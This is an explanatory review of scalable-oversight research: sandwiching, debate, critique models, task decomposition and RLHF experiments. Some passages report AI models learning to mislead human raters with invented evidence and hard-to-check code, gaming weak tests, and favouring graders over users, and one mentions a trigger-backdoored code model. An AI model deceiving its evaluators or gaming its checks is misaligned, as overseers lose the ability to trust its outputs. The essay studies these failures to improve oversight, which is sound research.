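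Only the last of the three NYU debate studies clearly received money from Open Philanthropy. Michael and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the National Science Foundation for supporting Bowman, but do not say which Open Philanthropy award the money came from. The one-turn study appeared in the same month as the call's awards, too early to be a result of them, and its acknowledgements name other funders. The two-turn paper has no acknowledgements, but Bowman's slides list Open Philanthropy among the funders of his NYU work generally, so it may have helped fund that study too.

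### People questioning an unreliable model

During the NYU work, Bowman also led an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It was the first experiment modelled on Cotra's sandwiching proposal. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) thank Cotra for comments but do not mention a grant.

They gave people a chat assistant that was often wrong and asked them to use it however they liked to find the right answers. One task was MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects such as law and medicine. The other was QuALITY with a five-minute limit. Five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions with the assistant, then another 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

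| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, best method | 66 | 67 |
| One person with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Vote of four people, no model | 66 | 50 |
| Vote of four people, each with the model | 78 | 86 |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

People using the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant alone on both tasks. They also scored higher than unaided people, by 18 points on one task and 28 on the other. The largest gain was 36 points on QuALITY, between the group vote of people with the assistant and the group vote of people without it.

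The participants worked out their own ways of supervising the model. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked it to define terms before showing it the whole question. They also cleared the conversation and asked about each possible answer separately to see whether its responses contradicted each other. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations and searched the story to check that these were real. Some of this resembles amplification, except that here people decided how to divide each question.

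The experiment relaxed Cotra's design by having participants only talk to the model, never train it, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts. It also departed from the design by showing participants the correct answer after every question. This weakens the test more, because it let them find out which strategies worked, and people supervising a model that knows more than they do would have no answer key. Seeing the answers probably taught participants little about the subjects, and their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, but it may have taught them when to trust the model.

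Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants from each task, because that person scored higher alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) than the model and far higher than the other participants. The exclusions make sense because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. But they also remove the people the model was least likely to help, so the average gain looks larger than it would be for a random group of raters. With four people left per task, the exact figures are not very reliable.

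The assistant raised people's accuracy and also their confidence, which went from 54% to 80% on MMLU. When the combined vote reached the highest confidence the scoring allowed (99%), it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. The researchers noticed participants accepting plausible, confidently stated falsehoods on subjects they could not check, which is the failure Cotra was worried about.

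### Models that point out flaws

OpenAI tested another of the call's suggestions, a critique model that points out flaws in another model's work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise short summaries of some aspect of a text. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had eight critiques from the model than when they worked alone.

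To check whether raters were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, Saunders and colleagues had writers hide a known flaw in some of the summaries. Raters with help found the flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for raters without help. The same writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, against 73% without assistance, so the help produced more good criticisms without noticeably lowering average quality.

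McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, with a much stronger critic, CriticGPT, based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT towards critiques that contractors rated highly. The inserted bugs gave raters something specific to look for, without which they often disagreed about which critique was better.

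CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. A person had already caught these bugs once, so the comparison provides little evidence about mistakes that nobody notices.

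The main drawback was false alarms. If an invented bug convinces a rater, the rater gives a correct answer a bad score. Critics that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also made more trivial complaints and invented more bugs. CriticGPT did both less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or add to them, their reviews were more thorough than those they wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. The researchers could adjust how many problems the critic listed, but did not know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms would produce the best training data.

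They also looked for mistakes that earlier raters had missed. They ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of which were not about code, and asked a second rater to recheck the answers where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the score substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor score only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the critic chose which answers were rechecked. It may have been good at finding suspicious answers, at persuading people that they were bad, or both.

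In a harder test by McAleese and colleagues, critiques did not significantly help contractors identify correct code. The contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one of which passed its tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The researchers had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool people, but produced only one critique of each, using an early version of the critic. More computing power for the critic might have changed the outcome. Still, this was their most direct test of whether raters reach the right verdict, and it involved the kind of error that most needs catching.

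OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT had influenced the code reviewer for Codex, its coding agent, but that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use. The new reviewer had the same trade-off between catching bugs and raising false alarms, though GPT-5.1-Codex caught more bugs than GPT-5 and raised fewer false alarms.

The form of the help matters as well as its accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how well raters check facts in a model's answers. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. Giving the human raters an AI assistant improved their accuracy further. But they relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when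 it showed only search results and evidence. This fits the first NYU study, where quotations helped and arguments did not.

### Splitting the work into smaller questions

Mohit Iyyer, who also received an award from the call, co-wrote *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a study of splitting up the evaluation of long summaries. When raters judged each clause separately instead of scoring the whole summary for faithfulness to its source, the standard deviation between their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8. Rating only half of the clauses gave similar results to rating all of them, which would save a lot of work. However, raters could agree more closely and still make the same mistakes.

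In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (February 2026) applied the idea before the model starts work. Someone who asks a model to build a website may not know what to specify, like the buyer in Wentworth's fusion-plant example, and may be unable to check the finished code. Their system breaks the request into a tree of topics, asks simple multiple-choice or ranking questions about each one, and revises the remaining topics based on the answers. The user can also reply "don't know" or "don't care". A model then writes a full specification, which is scored by the share of the user's actual requirements it meets.

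The headline 54% improvement is the relative gain when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the specification, from 0.359 with ordinary conversation to 0.554. But Gemini's coding tool scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, so the gain over that tool is 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system scored 0.618, only slightly above the 0.597 that Claude Code reached without asking questions.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users. A language model played the non-expert, using the complete list of requirements, and another model did the scoring. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulation against some real conversations, but a simulated user can always consult the list for an answer, while a real person may never have considered the question. They also ran a trial with one real non-expert and ten websites. The specifications came closer to the requirements as that person answered more questions,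 but the trial had no comparison with ordinary conversation.

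## Experiments that train models on the feedback

The raters in these tests judged answers that already existed. In training, the model's answers change in response to the ratings, so the kinds of mistakes that raters tend to approve become more common. Even with the same help, raters who catch 95% of wrong answers in a test may catch far fewer once a model has trained on their ratings.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the effect. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for where RLHF ends up if training works perfectly:

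new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / γ)

Here γ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose raters approve every correct answer and reject 95% of wrong ones, scoring approved answers 1 and rejected answers 0. With γ = 0.2, training multiplies the probability of an approved answer relative to a rejected one by about 148. The table applies this to an easy question, which the original model answers correctly 60% of the time, and a hard one, which it answers correctly 2% of the time.

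| Share of the model's answers | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 96.4% | 2% | 26% |
| Wrong, but raters approve | 2% | 3.2% | 5% | 66% |
| Wrong, and raters reject | 38% | 0.4% | 93% | 8% |

Training makes the model more accurate on both questions. But the raters catch only about 11% of the remaining wrong answers, and on the hard question they approve 92% of answers though only 26% are correct. Real training does not reach this ideal, and it uses a reward model that makes its own mistakes. Still, the raters' approval is a poor measure of whether training has worked, so an experiment needs a better check on the final answers.

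### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) included such a check. The OpenAI team published their results a month before the call, so its grants did not fund the work. They trained GPT-3 to summarise novels using a simple form of amplification, in which a program did all the splitting of text into sections.

The program cut each book into about 200 passages on average, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise, and repeated this until a single summary covered the whole book. Contractors wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers used these comparisons for RLHF. Contractors judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which was made up of other summaries at every level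 above the lowest. A contractor took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, in total over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

For the final test, two contractors read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's summaries out of seven. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

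People who had not read a book could therefore train a model whose summaries sometimes satisfied people who had. Wu and colleagues did not train another model on ratings of whole-book summaries, because collecting those ratings would have cost too much. Their experiment therefore shows that splitting the task can work, but not how much it lowers the summaries' quality.

Training on the upper levels of the tree was disappointing. A model trained only on the opening passages and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, possibly because contractors agreed less with each other when working from incoherent summaries. Leike and colleagues had warned of this danger in recursive reward modeling.

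Some mistakes came from splitting books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and summarized the request as a marriage proposal. A detail that matters only at the end of a mystery novel may also be left out of the first summary, and raters evaluating higher-level summaries would not know it was missing.

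### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when raters have no help and little time. They trained small models with about 7 billion parameters to answer QuALITY questions and to write short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers checked the raters' decisions against answer keys and much larger sets of tests.

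The researchers trained one question-answering model on ratings of similar answers and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests.

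| Source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs that raters approved | Raters' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the raters had not become careless.

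The question-answering models invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the invented evidence was more convincing and their arguments contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test a student thought of. One of its programs passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

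Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a certain trigger, but theirs did little better than chance. One explanation is that a model can learn what persuades people without representing its answer as false, so the method may have had no lie to detect.

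This is strong evidence that naive feedback can fail in the way Cotra feared. The programming result is less direct evidence than the others because the model trained on simple tests rather than people's ratings. None of the raters had a critique model or an opposing debater, so the experiment does not show whether such help would have prevented the problem. Bowman and He He are among the paper's authors, and Good Ventures lists He He as a recipient under truthful and honest AI, but this does not establish that the grants paid for the paper.

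### Training models to debate

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train models with one of these remedies in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies of a small version of Llama 3 defended opposing answers to a QuALITY question in two speeches each. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on people's verdicts from earlier experiments. It saw only the debaters' speeches, including any quotations from the story.

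At each turn, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches and the debate continued from both. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side at the end. Training then made the debater more likely to give speeches like the higher-scoring one. Scoring did not use the correct answers.

On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate transcripts. The researchers also trained a consultant. The judge sided with it 50% of the time after training, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

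Training also led the debater to quote 96% more words from the story and the consultant to quote 70% fewer, although the second figure is barely significant. The researchers then had GPT-4o, without any special training, judge the same models. Its verdicts closely matched the original judge's for the debaters (a correlation of 0.98) but much less well for the consultants (0.51), which suggests that the consultants had learned what appealed to one particular judge.

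This experiment gives little support to the theory that debate works because each side exposes the other's lies. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Debates in which each side gave only one speech, with no chance to reply, worked just as well. Most of the benefit seems to come from seeing the best evidence for both answers together.

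The judge was a model, and human judges might be easier or harder to mislead. The debaters also argued for assigned answers, so the experiment did not test Irving and colleagues' hope that a model trained through debate would choose honest answers itself. Arnesen and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for supporting Bowman but do not name the award.

### Papers by the other recipients

Greg Durrett, Victor Veitch and Yoav Artzi each co-wrote a paper on training with human feedback that acknowledges Open Philanthropy. None of the papers names the award, so a connection to the call is plausible but unproven.

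Durrett's paper with Singhal, Xu and colleagues, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), shows how training can magnify a small bias in ratings. It used WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between long answers to questions. People had chosen the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and RLHF increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in score remained. For technical questions, 53% remained, so length did not explain all of the improvement.

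They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length. Language models simulating human raters preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. These raters may have favoured long answers, which can also be more informative. Even so, the comparison casts doubt on how much the ordinary RLHF model had learned from its reward model besides writing longer answers.

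Wang, Veitch and colleagues tried to reduce the incentive to exploit a reward model by replacing its score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of an answer that is already good enough. Suppose one answer beats this reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With γ = 1, training on the original scores raises the second answer's probability relative to the first by a factor of ten, while training on the new scores raises it by a factor of only 1.01. The smaller factor makes sense because a reward model is unlikely to reliably tell two such answers apart.

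Transforming the reward scores improved results when researchers trained a model to be both helpful and harmless, although other models judged the outputs. When developers add up several scores, the transformation favours answers that do well on all of them. But with a single reward model, it never changes which of two answers to the same question scores higher, so if raters prefer a persuasive falsehood to the truth, the transformed score still favours the falsehood.

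In Suhr and Artzi (2022), *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, human players typed instructions to a software partner in a card-collecting game and pressed buttons to approve or disapprove of what it did. Over 11 rounds of play and retraining, the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Players had also learned to give instructions that suited it, so the researchers ran the first and last versions side by side. The first carried out 70.4% of instructions correctly and the last 83.6%, which means that most of the improvement came from the software rather than from the players adapting. However, the players knew what they had asked for and could see whether the partner did it, so they had little of the disadvantage that Cotra wanted to study.

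No paper by Faramarz Fekri or Daniel Kang has a clear connection to the award, though one may exist.

### Training on checked results

Since the call, developers have trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, largely on results that a program can check. They give the model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, and let it make many attempts. A program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers train agents similarly, on tasks where a program can check the final state, such as whether repaired software now works.

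This is an outcome metric, the kind of signal Cotra hoped developers could avoid. A program can mark millions of attempts cheaply, and it can confirm a correct answer that its developers could not have found. Confident prose is also less likely to earn a wrong answer a high score. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero on reasoning because models can exploit them during large-scale training. R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

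The danger depends on what the check leaves out. Profit is a risky check because a company can raise it through theft. Checking the answer to a mathematics problem is safer because a model has few objectionable ways to get it right. Software tests fall in between, because a program can pass them without doing what its user needs, and an agent may be able to alter them.

When Wen and colleagues trained a model on the two simplest tests, it produced programs that fooled people. Rewarding actual correctness instead improved accuracy, and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. An outcome metric can therefore be safer than poor human feedback if it measures nearly everything that matters. For programming, that took an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people with no time limit, and there is no equivalent for legal advice or a business plan.

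Cotra also asked about combining an outcome metric with human feedback. Developers now routinely do this because they still need human preferences for qualities such as tone that no program can check, but this is not a controlled test. A good test would use something like her negotiation game and vary how often raters notice a lie, to find the point at which training starts to favour lying. No such experiment seems to have been published.

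In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research examined a related conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

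This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to how it will be graded, as well as improve at its tasks. A model that behaves well only to satisfy the grader may stop when the grader's wishes change. But the evidence comes from one run of one model, and the researchers created the conflict by giving the model beliefs it would not otherwise have had. The result does not show how often a released model, with safety training, would act against its users, or whether better human feedback would have counteracted the trend, which was the subject of Cotra's question.

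### Reflection, rating checks and human labour

Three of Cotra's other requests have received much less attention. Her proposed curriculum, in which raters think for longer and longer before giving their ratings, still seems not to have been tested directly. Wu and colleagues' model generalised from the opening of a book to the whole book, but this required it to handle a larger task rather than predict a more considered judgment. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models learned from raters who had no time limit, and the model trained with it still misled people who had three minutes. However, they did not compare ratings of the same answers after different amounts of thought, so their result does not settle the question either.

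Automatic checks on ratings have had more testing. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses influence functions, which estimate how each rating in the training data affects a reward model's performance on a small trusted set. When people reviewed the 100 ratings that looked most suspect, they judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties, so discarding all 100 would have removed many good ratings. Another experiment used expert feedback to guide non-expert labellers, but it simulated the labellers with formulas.

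Another approach adjusts ratings instead of discarding them. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), a language model reads a rater's written explanation and assigns a new score under a common set of rules. This can help when two raters agree but use the scale differently, but it is less likely to help when a rater explains a mistaken judgment convincingly.

Suhr and Artzi tested simple checks in actual training. They discarded a player's approval of a move when the rules of the game showed the move was a mistake, and they applied some ratings to earlier moves that had received none. With both changes, the model learned slightly faster at first, but a version trained without them soon caught up. Singhal and colleagues removed ratings until long and short answers won equally often. On the technical questions, this produced shorter answers that simulated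 raters preferred, but on WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance at predicting people's choices. These checks work best when developers already know what kind of error to look for, and none of the experiments shows that they can catch a mistake that both raters and developers would miss.

The best evidence on human labour comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared two ways for contractors to spend their time on short passages. A model trained on 10,000 example summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 examples. They estimated that an example took 6.5 minutes, including reading time, and a comparison took 1.8, so the first model's data took about 1,380 hours of work and the second's about 2,170. With half as much of each kind of data, the two models were about equally good, so a smaller experiment could easily have missed the difference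 in quality.

However, both methods relied on people working without help, while Cotra's request concerned techniques for helping them, such as debate or critique models. Testing such a technique would require training models with and without it at several levels of labour, and there seems to be no good test of this kind yet.
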